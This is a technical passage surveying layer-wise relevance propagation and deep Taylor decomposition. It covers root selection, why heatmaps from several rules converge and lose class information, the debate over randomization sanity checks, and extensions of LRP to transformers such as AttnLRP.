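Replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, would remove the borders between regions, and a root could then lie anywhere. But a first-order expansion would no longer be exact, and a good approximation might need very many higher-order terms. A further obstacle, from Sixt and Landgraf's fourth proposition, is that the relevance of a layer already contains a derivative, so expanding it means differentiating again. A network of $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$, and they consider it unclear how such chains of derivatives behave.

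### A test on a random network

Sixt and Landgraf also tested how often the roots lie in the right region. They used a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons, with random weights and no positive biases. They left it untrained because one network with inconsistent roots is enough to refute a general claim. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1, computed the roots of the training-free method explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Their relevances matched those of Captum, a library of explanation methods, to within $10^{-8}$.

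For the γ-rule with γ = 1, the gradients matched for 38.70% of the roots. The z-rule, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule also fell short of the 100% the theory would require. Sixt and Landgraf did not test the $z^B$-rule. They expect deeper networks, which can have many more linear regions, to do worse.

The 38.70% figure is hard to interpret as an error rate. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the share of roots in the input's region may be even lower. But the test would reject A's root in the toy network, where the expansion is exact. The paper's pseudocode also differs from the derivation. It moves the input until the pre-activation falls by the neuron's relevance, whereas the pre-activation at the root of the relevance model is zero. The two agree only when relevance equals pre-activation. E has a relevance of 0.75 and a pre-activation of 0.5,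 so the pseudocode would move past the root to a pre-activation of −0.25.

In 13.85% of cases under the γ-rule, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input. Sixt and Landgraf say that such roots do not explain the output. Some of these cases may be harmless, because the pseudocode takes a step of length zero when a neuron has zero relevance and so returns the input itself.

These doubts concern the percentages more than the conclusion. The root of F already shows that the training-free method can place a root outside the region in which a neuron's relevance keeps its form, and the rules do not prevent this. Comparing gradients does not measure how much relevance the approximation then misplaces. One could measure that by expanding the actual relevance at each root and recording the residual, as with E and F.

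### Do the bounds settle the choice?

Montavon and colleagues leave the choice of root point open and use the range of possible inputs to narrow it down. Sixt and Landgraf object that this range does not determine a unique root. Montavon and colleagues' argument is strongest for bounded pixels, because a lower and an upper limit together exclude more roots than a lower limit alone.

For a single neuron, one can write down exactly which divisions of relevance remain. Let $r_i = w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde x_i)$ be the relevance that neuron $j$ gives to pixel $i$. Moving the pixel anywhere within its bounds lowers the pre-activation by at most $q_{ij}$, the numerator of the $z^B$-rule. A division therefore has an admissible root and no negative shares exactly when

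$$0 \le r_i \le q_{ij} \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_i r_i = R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the neuron's pre-activation, as in the one-layer network.

For the example neuron with bounds of 0 and 1, the $q_{ij}$ are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and the relevance is 0.5. Pixel 3 must receive nothing, which excludes the w²-rule. The positivity requirement excludes the z-rule. But any division of the 0.5 between pixels 1 and 2 is allowed, from (0.5, 0) at the root (0.3, 0.2, 0) to (0, 0.5) at the root (0.8, 0.7, 0). The z⁺-rule gives one end of this range and the $z^B$-rule gives the middle. So even with exact bounds, the theory permits a heatmap in which only the bright pixel is relevant and another in which only the dark pixel is.

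The bounds allow only one division of a neuron's relevance among its inputs in special cases. For example, the division is unique if the pre-activation at the minimum corner is exactly zero, so that every pixel has to move all the way to its corner value, or if only one pixel can lower the pre-activation. A first-layer neuron in VGG-11 has 27 inputs, and the possible divisions of its relevance generally form a 26-dimensional set.

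Choosing the nearest root in the box would single out one root, but that root has no simple formula. The $z^B$-rule instead moves every pixel by the same fraction of the distance to its corner value. This convention is reasonable because it favours no pixel in advance, but it does not follow from Taylor's theorem or from the bounds.

The bounds also don't answer the objections about several layers. F's root is a possible image, but the network still changes its behaviour on the way there. All the roots in the example with the swapped pixels also lie between 0 and 1. In the hidden layers, the activations usually have no upper limit, so the range of admissible roots is even wider.

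### Replies and repairs

Montavon and colleagues presented the relevance model as an approximation from the start. In their tutorial, they claim only that LRP corresponds to a deep Taylor decomposition "in some cases." In their later argument about nested sums, Samek and colleagues likewise argue that the top-down term varies little, not that it is constant. Sixt and Landgraf reply that no constant could hold for all inputs, although a local one might be right if the root stayed in the input's linear region.

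The two sides are therefore closer on the mathematics than the tone of the criticism suggests. They disagree more about how much confidence the derivation deserves. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview in which Holzinger and colleagues attribute LRP's trustworthiness to its theoretical underpinning. The derivation is too limited to support that claim. It gives exact results for one neuron and for one hidden layer, and a plausible way of extending them. It does not show that a deep network's heatmap is correct, or even that the rule used was the only reasonable one. In their 2019 overview of LRP, Montavon and colleagues themselves advise users to ask which kind of explanation people find most understandable.

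PatternAttribution, by Kindermans and colleagues, takes the choice of root away from the user by learning it from data. In its simplest form, the search direction for neuron $j$ is the covariance between each input and the neuron's pre-activation, $v_i = \operatorname{cov}(x_i, z_j)$. The products $v_i w_{ij}$ then add up to the variance of the pre-activation, so the general propagation rule becomes

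$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}\operatorname{cov}(x_i, z_j)}{\operatorname{var}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

An input's share is the part of the neuron's variation that comes through that input. If the pixels vary independently and equally, these shares follow the w²-rule, and the example neuron divides its relevance in the ratio 4 : 4 : 1. If the first two pixels instead have a correlation of 0.75 and everything else stays the same, each of the three pixels receives a third of the relevance. The root is then (0.633, 0.367, −0.333), whose third pixel is darker than black.

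Learning the direction answers the complaint that the choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't keep the root within the bounds or in the linear region. It also makes the explanation depend on the dataset used to compute the covariances, so the same network and image can have different heatmaps. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found, in *When Explanations Lie*, that PatternAttribution and deep Taylor decomposition are among the methods whose heatmaps don't depend on the parameters of later layers.

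*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (October 2024) responds directly to this criticism, accepting that roots can leave the locally linear area and that the method can fail as a result. It proposes to learn a general procedure for finding roots by gradient descent, using a derived relationship between ideal roots and the relevances passed down, and to select the final root under constraints. The paper reports significantly better explanations for a range of classifiers. This approach could keep roots inside the locally linear area, but it leaves the theory as open as before, because the chosen objective now determines the root and a different objective could lead to a different heatmap.

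Sixt and Landgraf saw no way to solve the problems they had found. They recommended other approaches, such as measuring which information can be deleted from an image without changing the output. Sixt (2024) repeated in his dissertation that the method is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient times input.

A rule with a weak Taylor justification may still produce good heatmaps. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared four LRP rules on synthetic graphs in which the nodes that determined the class were known. On the graphs with structured patterns, where the classifiers were perfectly accurate, the ε-rule and γ-rule always ranked a correct node first and put about 93 to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes. The αβ-rule and z⁺-rule ranked a correct node first in only about 60 to 64% of cases and put about 55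 to 67% of the relevance on the correct nodes.

The ε-rule, which does not expand at a root, thus did better than the z⁺-rule, which was designed to expand at an admissible root. But in Arras and colleagues' test with coloured objects, using the z⁺-rule in the hidden layers worked best. Whether a rule has an admissible root is therefore a poor guide to how well it will find the relevant inputs in a particular network.

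## Do the heatmaps depend on what the network decided?

Suppose a photograph shows a zebra next to an elephant, and a classifier gives both classes a positive score. The heatmap for "zebra" should differ from the heatmap for "elephant," but in deep networks the z⁺-rule often produces almost the same heatmap for both because of how it divides relevance.

### How repeated averaging removes the class

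For a given image, a z⁺ step from one layer to the layer below is a multiplication by a matrix:

$$R^{\text{lower}} = Z\,R^{\text{upper}}, \qquad Z_{ij} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}.$$

Column $j$ holds the fractions of upper neuron $j$'s relevance that go to each lower neuron. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. The entries depend on the weights and the forward-pass activations, which are the same for every class one might explain. The choice of class therefore directly affects only the relevances at the top of the network.

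Suppose a network has two neurons in each layer, and every layer has the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The explanation starts from (1, 0) for the first class and from (0, 1) for the second.

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Difference in the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
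| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 5 | (0.57247, 0.42753) | (0.57004, 0.42996) | 0.0024 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two vectors by 0.3, and both approach (4/7, 3/7), which the matrix leaves unchanged. After fourteen layers the difference is smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size, so rounding may erase it.

Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives one matrix with two nearly equal columns. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one column has rank one and turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. The class score still determines the total relevance, but the usual rescaling before drawing removes that difference too.

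The process can also be seen as repeated averaging, since the heatmap of an upper neuron is a weighted average of the heatmaps of the neurons below it, with the entries of its column as weights. This makes the heatmaps more alike with each layer, and faster the more the columns overlap. The overlap of two columns is the sum of the smaller entries in each row, which in the example is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The two upper neurons share this part of their averages, so their heatmaps can differ by at most 0.3 times the largest difference between heatmaps in the layer below.

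### Where real networks differ from the example

In a real network, the matrices differ between layers and between images. The common pattern therefore depends on the image, and a heatmap can closely follow a zebra's outline without depending on the class "zebra."

Real layers are also much wider. Suppose a fully connected layer has thousands of equally active inputs, and weights of equal size and random sign. Two neurons in the layer above then overlap by about half. The other halves of their averages are also similar, because each combines the heatmaps of many neurons. So a wide layer like this may remove class information faster than the factor of 0.3 in the example.

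Convolutional layers remove it more slowly. Two neurons that cover distant parts of the image share no inputs, so their columns do not overlap and their heatmaps need not converge. A convolution with 1 × 1 filters does not mix locations, so relevance converges only among the channels at each location. Larger filters overlap and gradually connect the whole image. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the maps in the last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 positions, and three successive 3 × 3 convolutions connect the centre of such a map to every position in it.

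Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of the result for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are orthogonal, the product of the matrices converges to rank one. A network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem describes a tendency and does not determine how close a given network comes to rank one. If G and H in the two-layer example are treated as two classes instead of being added, their heatmaps, scaled to sum to 1, are (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), which are still easy to tell apart.

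The $z^B$-rule in the first layer adds one more averaging step, since its fractions are also non-negative and sum to 1 when the bounds enclose the image. Such bounds can sharpen or blur a heatmap, but they cannot restore class information that the layers above have removed.

Negative fractions can prevent the convergence. A matrix with columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which also each add up to 1, doubles the difference between two classes instead of shrinking it. The z-rule avoids the problem because it allows negative fractions, although differences that grow from layer to layer can also make a heatmap noisy.

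### Measurements on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested how far the convergence goes in practice. They computed heatmaps for 200 images using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and ran three tests.

One experiment compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The z⁺-rule and the other converging methods scored very close to 1, and the remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

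In another test, Sixt and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random values, starting at the last layer and working down. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed this check in 2018, reasoning that a heatmap cannot explain a decision if it stays the same when the weights behind the decision change. For one group of methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, the VGG-16 heatmaps stayed similar to the originals even after some convolutional layers were randomized. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the inverted heatmap and kept the higher similarity.

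The remaining test did not use SSIM or change the weights. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevances in an upper layer with random numbers and passed them down. They then measured the cosine similarity between the results of different random starts, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. All the methods they tested reached at least 0.99, except the z-rule and DeepLIFT, which explains a score by comparing activations with those for a reference input. The αβ-rule converged less strongly on VGG-16 with α = 5 and β = 4. For the z⁺-rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the small six-layer network.

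DeepLIFT helps confirm the cause. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence, two separate chains of matrices remained, and the method converged as the theorem predicts.

In one example, they computed heatmaps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph with VGG-16 and scaled both to the range from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of their difference was only 0.000371.

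Two years earlier, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had found the same behaviour with the original deep Taylor configuration, which uses the $z^B$-rule in the first layer and the $z^+$-rule above. For each photograph, they made one heatmap for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes together, picked at random from the top hundred. All four heatmaps were almost identical on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For photographs with both zebras and elephants, the heatmap for either class marked both animals.

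Gu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of active neurons and the choices made in max-pooling, which determine where relevance can flow and do not depend on the class. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the z-rule sends relevance through the same active neurons but did not converge in the tests by Sixt and colleagues, who also reject the explanation. The pattern of active neurons limits where relevance can go, but only repeated averaging explains why the amounts become the same.

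### Subtracting the heatmap of the other classes

Gu and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation. It computes a second heatmap for an opposing concept, such as "not a zebra," subtracts it from the first, and sets negative results to zero:

$$R^{\text{contrastive}} = \max\big(0,\; R - R^{\text{opposing}}\big).$$

One version starts the second heatmap by spreading the zebra's score equally over all other classes. The other version reverses the signs of the weights into the zebra neuron, so whatever lowered the zebra score receives positive relevance. Both heatmaps start with the same total relevance, so neither needs rescaling before the subtraction.

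In the example with two neurons per layer, subtracting the second class's heatmap from the first's after five layers leaves 0.0024 and −0.0024. The contrastive heatmap is therefore (0.0024, 0). It correctly marks the first input as favouring the first class, but 99.8% of the relevance has cancelled and the heatmap is no longer conservative.

On VGG-16 the remaining differences were large enough to be useful. The contrastive heatmaps for "zebra" marked only the zebras, even in photographs with a herd of each species. Gu and colleagues also computed heatmaps for eight neurons in the first fully connected layer, using a photograph of a toy shop. The ordinary heatmaps were almost identical, but the contrastive ones showed that different neurons responded to different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda.

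To measure the improvement, they found the highest point of each heatmap on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced a patch of 9 × 9 pixels there with average values, and recorded how far the activation of the correct class fell:

| Method that chose the patch | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Deep Taylor rules | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
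| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The contrast helped clearly on AlexNet but only slightly on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients down through the network, and its heatmaps also depend little on the class. A method can therefore score well on a test that changes one patch by finding an important place in the image, whether or not its heatmaps differ between classes.

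A second test checked whether the most relevant area lay inside the box around the object. Pointing at the centre of the photograph does surprisingly well on ImageNet, so Gu and colleagues made the test harder by requiring all pixels above a threshold to lie in the box. The contrastive heatmaps did much better than the ordinary ones at every threshold, but contrastive heatmaps for closely related classes were still similar. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the convergence.

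### A network that answers questions

In the test with coloured objects by Arras and colleagues, the deep Taylor configuration came first among ten methods, which seems to contradict all this. The figures below show the average share of relevance on the object in question and on all objects together:

| Method | On the object in question | On any object |
|---|---|---|
| $z^B$-rule at the input, z⁺-rule above | 0.85 | 0.96 |
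| z⁺-rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Each scene contains at least three objects, so a heatmap that divided its relevance equally among them could put at most a third on the right one. The score of 0.85 shows that the heatmaps distinguished the right object from the others. Integrated gradients put just as much relevance on objects overall but identified the right one less reliably. Arras and colleagues also tried 100,000 harder questions involving comparisons and spatial relations. On those that the network answered correctly and that did not require counting, the deep Taylor configuration still put 0.82 of the relevance on the objects the question singles out.

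They considered whether the convergence might matter only in very deep networks, since theirs has 12 layers. This explanation is not convincing, because the small network tested by Sixt and colleagues had only six.

Sixt and Landgraf found a better one by repeating the experiment. They trained the same type of network to 93.47% accuracy, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues had reached. For 1,000 cases, they computed z⁺ heatmaps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same kind (such as "cube" instead of "sphere"), and for the correct answer to a different question about the same image.

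When Sixt and Landgraf explained the wrong answer instead of the correct one, the heatmap looked the same, but when they asked a different question, it highlighted other regions. Most pixels changed little in either comparison. But after scaling the heatmaps to the range from 0 to 1, they found about ten times as many pixels with a difference near 1 when they changed the question as when they changed the answer.

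The matrices explain both results. The network divides the image into 64 positions, forms all 4,096 pairs of them, and attaches an encoding of the question to each pair. Changing the question therefore changes the activations in the layers above, which changes the fractions the z⁺-rule uses to divide relevance. The choice of answer affects only the starting vector, whose influence disappears as relevance is passed back through the layers.

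Sixt and Landgraf describe this as information leaking from the question into the heatmap. That seems too harsh, because the network has to use the question to find the right object, and the heatmap correctly shows which object it used. The evidence for "cube" and for "sphere" should lie on the same object, so the mask of that object cannot distinguish the two explanations. The pattern within the object should differ, for instance in which edges count for each shape. The heatmaps did not show such a difference, so they cannot explain why the network answered "sphere" and not "cube."

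The same limitation matters when someone retrains only the last layers of a network for a new task. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the z⁺ heatmap would then stay the same even though the network now predicts something else.

### How much should a faithful heatmap change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test with random weights is a poor way to rank methods. The six authors include all five who published deep Taylor decomposition. They dispute that the test is a good measure of how much heatmaps depend on the network's parameters, not that a good heatmap should depend on them.

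Their main objection concerns the similarity measure. Besides a factor that compares average brightness, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two heatmaps in a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. With variances of 0.04 and a constant of 0.0009, the factor is only about 0.01, so the test would count the pair as very different. A method can therefore pass simply because its heatmaps are noisy, which gives an advantage to methods that use shattered gradients.

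Binder and colleagues also point out that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can make the output depend on it, so the grass should remain irrelevant. They randomized the upper layers of VGG-16 and computed heatmaps using a mixture of rules, with the $z^B$-rule at the input. Lake surfaces and grass stayed irrelevant, and the outline of a fish stayed relevant. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past the layer with random weights, the class scores before and after randomization were still clearly correlated, so a heatmap that changed completely would be misleading.

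They also compared the rankings with those from a test that blurs parts of the image and checks whether the score changes as the heatmap predicts. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but guided backpropagation ranks below those three in the test with random weights.

These objections weaken any conclusion based on SSIM, including those from the comparison between correct and random classes. Noise in the gradient may explain some of the gap between the z⁺-rule and the gradient in that comparison. The argument about irrelevant pixels also applies to two classes of the same network, because the classes share all layers except the last. Arras and colleagues likewise say that similar heatmaps for different classes are unsurprising in an image classifier.

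But the objections do not explain why random relevances in an upper layer all lead to the same heatmap. That test uses neither SSIM nor random weights, and its result agrees with the theorem. The objections also do not explain the results on photographs of zebras and elephants, where the relevant pixels should be in different places and subtracting the heatmaps revealed the difference.

Recent work still treats the problem as open. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) repeats that methods with modified backward rules often produce nearly identical images after randomization. It proposes that their heatmaps represent the input information a network uses for its decision, rather than a score for each input. This fits the question-answering network, where the heatmap showed which object the network used but not what it answered. *Local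 Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists failing sanity checks as the typical problem with such methods, although its example is guided backpropagation, not a deep Taylor rule.

### Mixing the rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) addressed the problem by using the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones, and their heatmaps changed with the class. Changing the rule in the fully connected layers makes sense because those layers mix relevance fastest. Montavon and colleagues had advised in their tutorial using few fully connected layers so that relevance would stay connected to the predicted concept.

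Sixt and colleagues tested this combination and found that it only partly helps. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the heatmaps, but mostly by altering the brightness of whole regions. The convergence starts again as soon as relevance enters the convolutional layers. By then the fully connected layers have determined how much relevance each coarse region gets, and the distribution of relevance within a region hardly depends on the class. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to scaling a fixed heatmap on a grid of 8 × 8 cells.

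A coarse grid is enough to separate a zebra from an elephant when they stand apart. It would be much less useful for deciding whether an animal's stripes or its shape led the network to classify it as a zebra, because both lie in the same cells.

The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, even at this coarse level. The network has only one fully connected layer, and an averaging layer just before it treats all positions alike. The convolutions below that layer mix relevance across nearly the whole image. In tests by Arras and colleagues, using the ε-rule in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results than the z⁺-rule, and using it in all fully connected layers was consistently worse. Their scores depend on finding the right object, not on separating answers, so greater sensitivity to the class would hardly raise them.

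### What positivity hides

The z⁺-rule has a related weakness that does not depend on depth. Suppose a neuron for "zebra" computes $\max(0,\; a_1 - a_2)$, where $a_1$ responds to stripes and $a_2$ to a trunk. Let the stripes give an activation of 3 and the evidence for a trunk increase:

| Trunk activation | Zebra score | Stripes and trunk under z⁺ | Under the z-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
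| 1 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 3 and −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 3 and −2 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0 | 3 and −2.9 |

Dividing each z⁺ heatmap by its largest value gives 1 and 0 in every row. Every row would then look like a clear zebra to a viewer, although in the last row the trunk has almost cancelled the evidence for a zebra. The z-rule shows this conflict, but it gives relevances that are much larger than the score.

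In deeper networks, evidence against a class can appear as evidence for it. In the two-layer example, neuron E inhibits H, and E is active partly because the second pixel is dark. With the z⁺-rule for H and the $z^B$-rule at the pixels, the heatmap of H is (0.2, 0.05, 0.25). With the z-rule for H, it is (0.15, −0.15, 0.5). The second pixel counts against H on balance, but the z⁺-rule drops the inhibition and keeps only the pixel's small contribution through F.

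Positivity is therefore a drawback when a classifier has to choose between similar classes, because it will usually have detected some evidence against each of them. Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative relevance is also crucial for avoiding the convergence. They add that its absence may matter less in some applications. In brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features may be enough to predict the disease, and the scan contains no competing object.

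Tests with known answers do not always reveal this drawback. Arras and colleagues made all relevances positive before scoring a heatmap, so getting the signs right did not improve a method's score. Their finding that the deep Taylor configuration is the most accurate therefore applies only to where the relevance is located.

The missing signs may also help explain why the z⁺-rule did worse than the ε-rule and the γ-rule on the synthetic graphs. They cannot be the only reason, because the αβ-rule did about as badly even though it normally assigns negative relevance as well as positive.

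## Does the decomposition work for networks not built from rectified units?

The derivation assumes ReLU neurons with non-negative activations and non-positive biases, in layers that combine their inputs with fixed weights or by pooling. Transformers, the architecture of current language models and many image models, break every one of these assumptions somewhere. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. The main components that process the embeddings cause different problems:

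| Component | What it computes | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth activation, such as GELU | A curve that resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero | Neurons are linear until they switch off; activations are non-negative |
| Layer normalization | Activations minus their mean, divided by their standard deviation | Weights are fixed; activations are non-negative |
| Attention | A weighted average of embeddings, with weights that depend on the input | Weights are fixed; layers only add or pool |
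| Residual connection | The sum of a block's input and its output | The terms of a sum are non-negative |

The linear layers of a transformer usually have biases of either sign, so the restriction on biases fails too.

### Smooth activations and signed sums

GELU multiplies the pre-activation $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With GELU instead of ReLU, the example neuron turns its pre-activation of 0.5 into an activation of 0.346. GELU is zero at $z = 0$, but its slope there is only 0.5, so expanding at this root accounts for 0.25 of the 0.346. Using the slope at the actual input gives 0.434, which is more than the activation.

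*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which extends LRP to transformers, avoids choosing a slope. An activation function has one input and one output, so the paper's identity rule passes all the relevance to that input unchanged. The example neuron's 0.346 moves to its pre-activation, and one of the linear rules then divides it among the neuron's inputs. The identity rule conserves relevance exactly, but it no longer depends on a root.

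Residual connections are sums, so the natural rule divides relevance in proportion to the terms. However, signed terms such as 3 and −3 can add to zero, so the all-zero root is no longer the only admissible one. If the terms are 3 and −2, a relevance of 1 splits into 3 and −2, and the shares grow without limit as the terms get closer to cancelling.

### Treating attention and normalization as constants

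Layer normalization causes a more drastic failure. Doubling all its inputs doubles both their distances from the mean and their standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The slope of the output in the direction of the input is therefore zero, so the relevances given by gradient times input add up to zero.

Layer normalization adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid division by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that gradient times input then preserves a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \text{variance})$ of the relevance. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, it preserves only 0.001%. Unlike batch normalization, layer normalization cannot be merged into a neighbouring layer, because its scaling changes with every input.

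Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant when they compute relevance. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 1, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the next layer assigns relevances of 2 and −1 to the normalized values, 1 and −1. With the standard deviation held constant, normalization is linear, and the z-rule assigns the inputs relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which preserves the total of 1. The true gradient would assign zero to both inputs, because two unequal numbers always normalize to 1 and −1.

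Attention gets the same treatment. For token $j$, an attention layer computes

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The attention weights $p_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one over $i$. To obtain them, the layer computes a score for how well token $i$ matches token $j$ and applies a softmax to the scores. Because the weights depend on the embeddings, gradient times input generally does not conserve relevance here either. With the weights held constant, the layer is linear, and the z-rule applies again. The price is that a token receives no relevance for directing attention towards other tokens.

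This simplification resembles the training-free relevance model, which also treats a varying factor as constant. The simplification is easy to program by blocking the gradient through the attention weights and standard deviations, then multiplying the resulting gradient by the input.

To measure the gains, Ali and colleagues started from an empty input and added the words or image regions back in order of relevance. They recorded the probability of the correct class along the way and computed the area under the resulting curve, which should be large. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, the third dataset contains tweets labelled by emotion, and the last contains handwritten digits divided into regions:

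| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Emotions | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.324 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
| Standard deviations constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

Most of the gain comes from the change to layer normalization. Holding only the attention weights constant helped little and made the result slightly worse on IMDB. With both changes, the sums of the relevances also followed the output much more closely. For the digits, by contrast, the sums from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the output. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to biases. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that this early implementation had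 no LRP rule for the smooth activations.

### Expanding the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues want relevance to reach the attention scores too, so they expand the softmax instead of holding its output constant. For one token, let $u_i$ be the attention scores and

$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

the attention weights. The derivative of weight $j$ with respect to score $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial u_i} = p_j\,(\delta_{ij} - p_i),$$

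where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. A first-order expansion at the actual scores gives

$$p_j = \sum_i p_j\,(\delta_{ij} - p_i)\,u_i + \tilde b_j.$$

The term $\tilde b_j$ contains everything that the sum does not explain. Each score receives the fraction of the relevance $R_j$ that its term makes up of $p_j$. The factor $p_j$ cancels from this fraction, and adding up over all weights gives the score's relevance:

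$$R_i^{\text{score}} = \sum_j u_i\,(\delta_{ij} - p_i)\,R_j = u_i\Big(R_i - p_i \sum_j R_j\Big).$$

For scores of 1.099 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the weights have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores receive $1.099 \times (0.6 - 0.75) = -0.165$ and 0. The remaining 1.165 goes to the bias term $\tilde b$. Achtibat and colleagues defend this term by noting that a softmax over $N$ scores returns $1/N$ even when all scores are zero, as if it had a bias.

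They place the rule within the framework of deep Taylor decomposition, but they don't expand at a root, because softmax outputs are positive for all finite scores and so have no root. They expand at the input instead, which, as they observe, amounts to applying gradient times input to one component rather than the whole network. The rule therefore has the same problem with shifted inputs as gradient times input. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances to −0.315 and 0.15.

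Attention also multiplies activations together. Achtibat and colleagues break each matrix product into sums and products of single numbers, and relate one of their rules to Shapley values. If a product is zero whenever either factor is missing, Shapley values assign half of the product to each factor. An attention weight of 0.75 and an embedding value of 2 would thus each receive half of their product's relevance, while the method of Ali and colleagues assigns all of it to the embedding.

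Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP outperformed the alternatives in faithfulness tests on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass. They use the ε-rule for linear layers in language models. In vision transformers, where they saw much more noise, they use the γ-rule.

### Newer work on transformers

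When relevance is divided equally between the two factors of each product, the shares in a product of three factors depend on the order of multiplication. In $(ab)c$, $c$ receives half of the relevance and $a$ and $b$ a quarter each. In $a(bc)$, $a$ receives half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by You, Zeng and colleagues, proves that AttnLRP's rules for products violate implementation invariance, the requirement that programs computing the same function have the same explanation. The paper confirms this on linear attention layers, which allow either order because they have no softmax between their matrix products.

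In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar find that unbalanced gradients in transformers violate a completeness property that convolutional networks naturally have. This agrees with Ali and colleagues' finding that attention and layer normalization break conservation.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the practical problem of having to write modified layers for every new architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, works on the graph of elementary operations that software already records to compute gradients, so the model does not need to be modified. The paper reports that DynamicLRP matched or exceeded specialized implementations in faithfulness on a vision transformer, VGG-16 and two language models.

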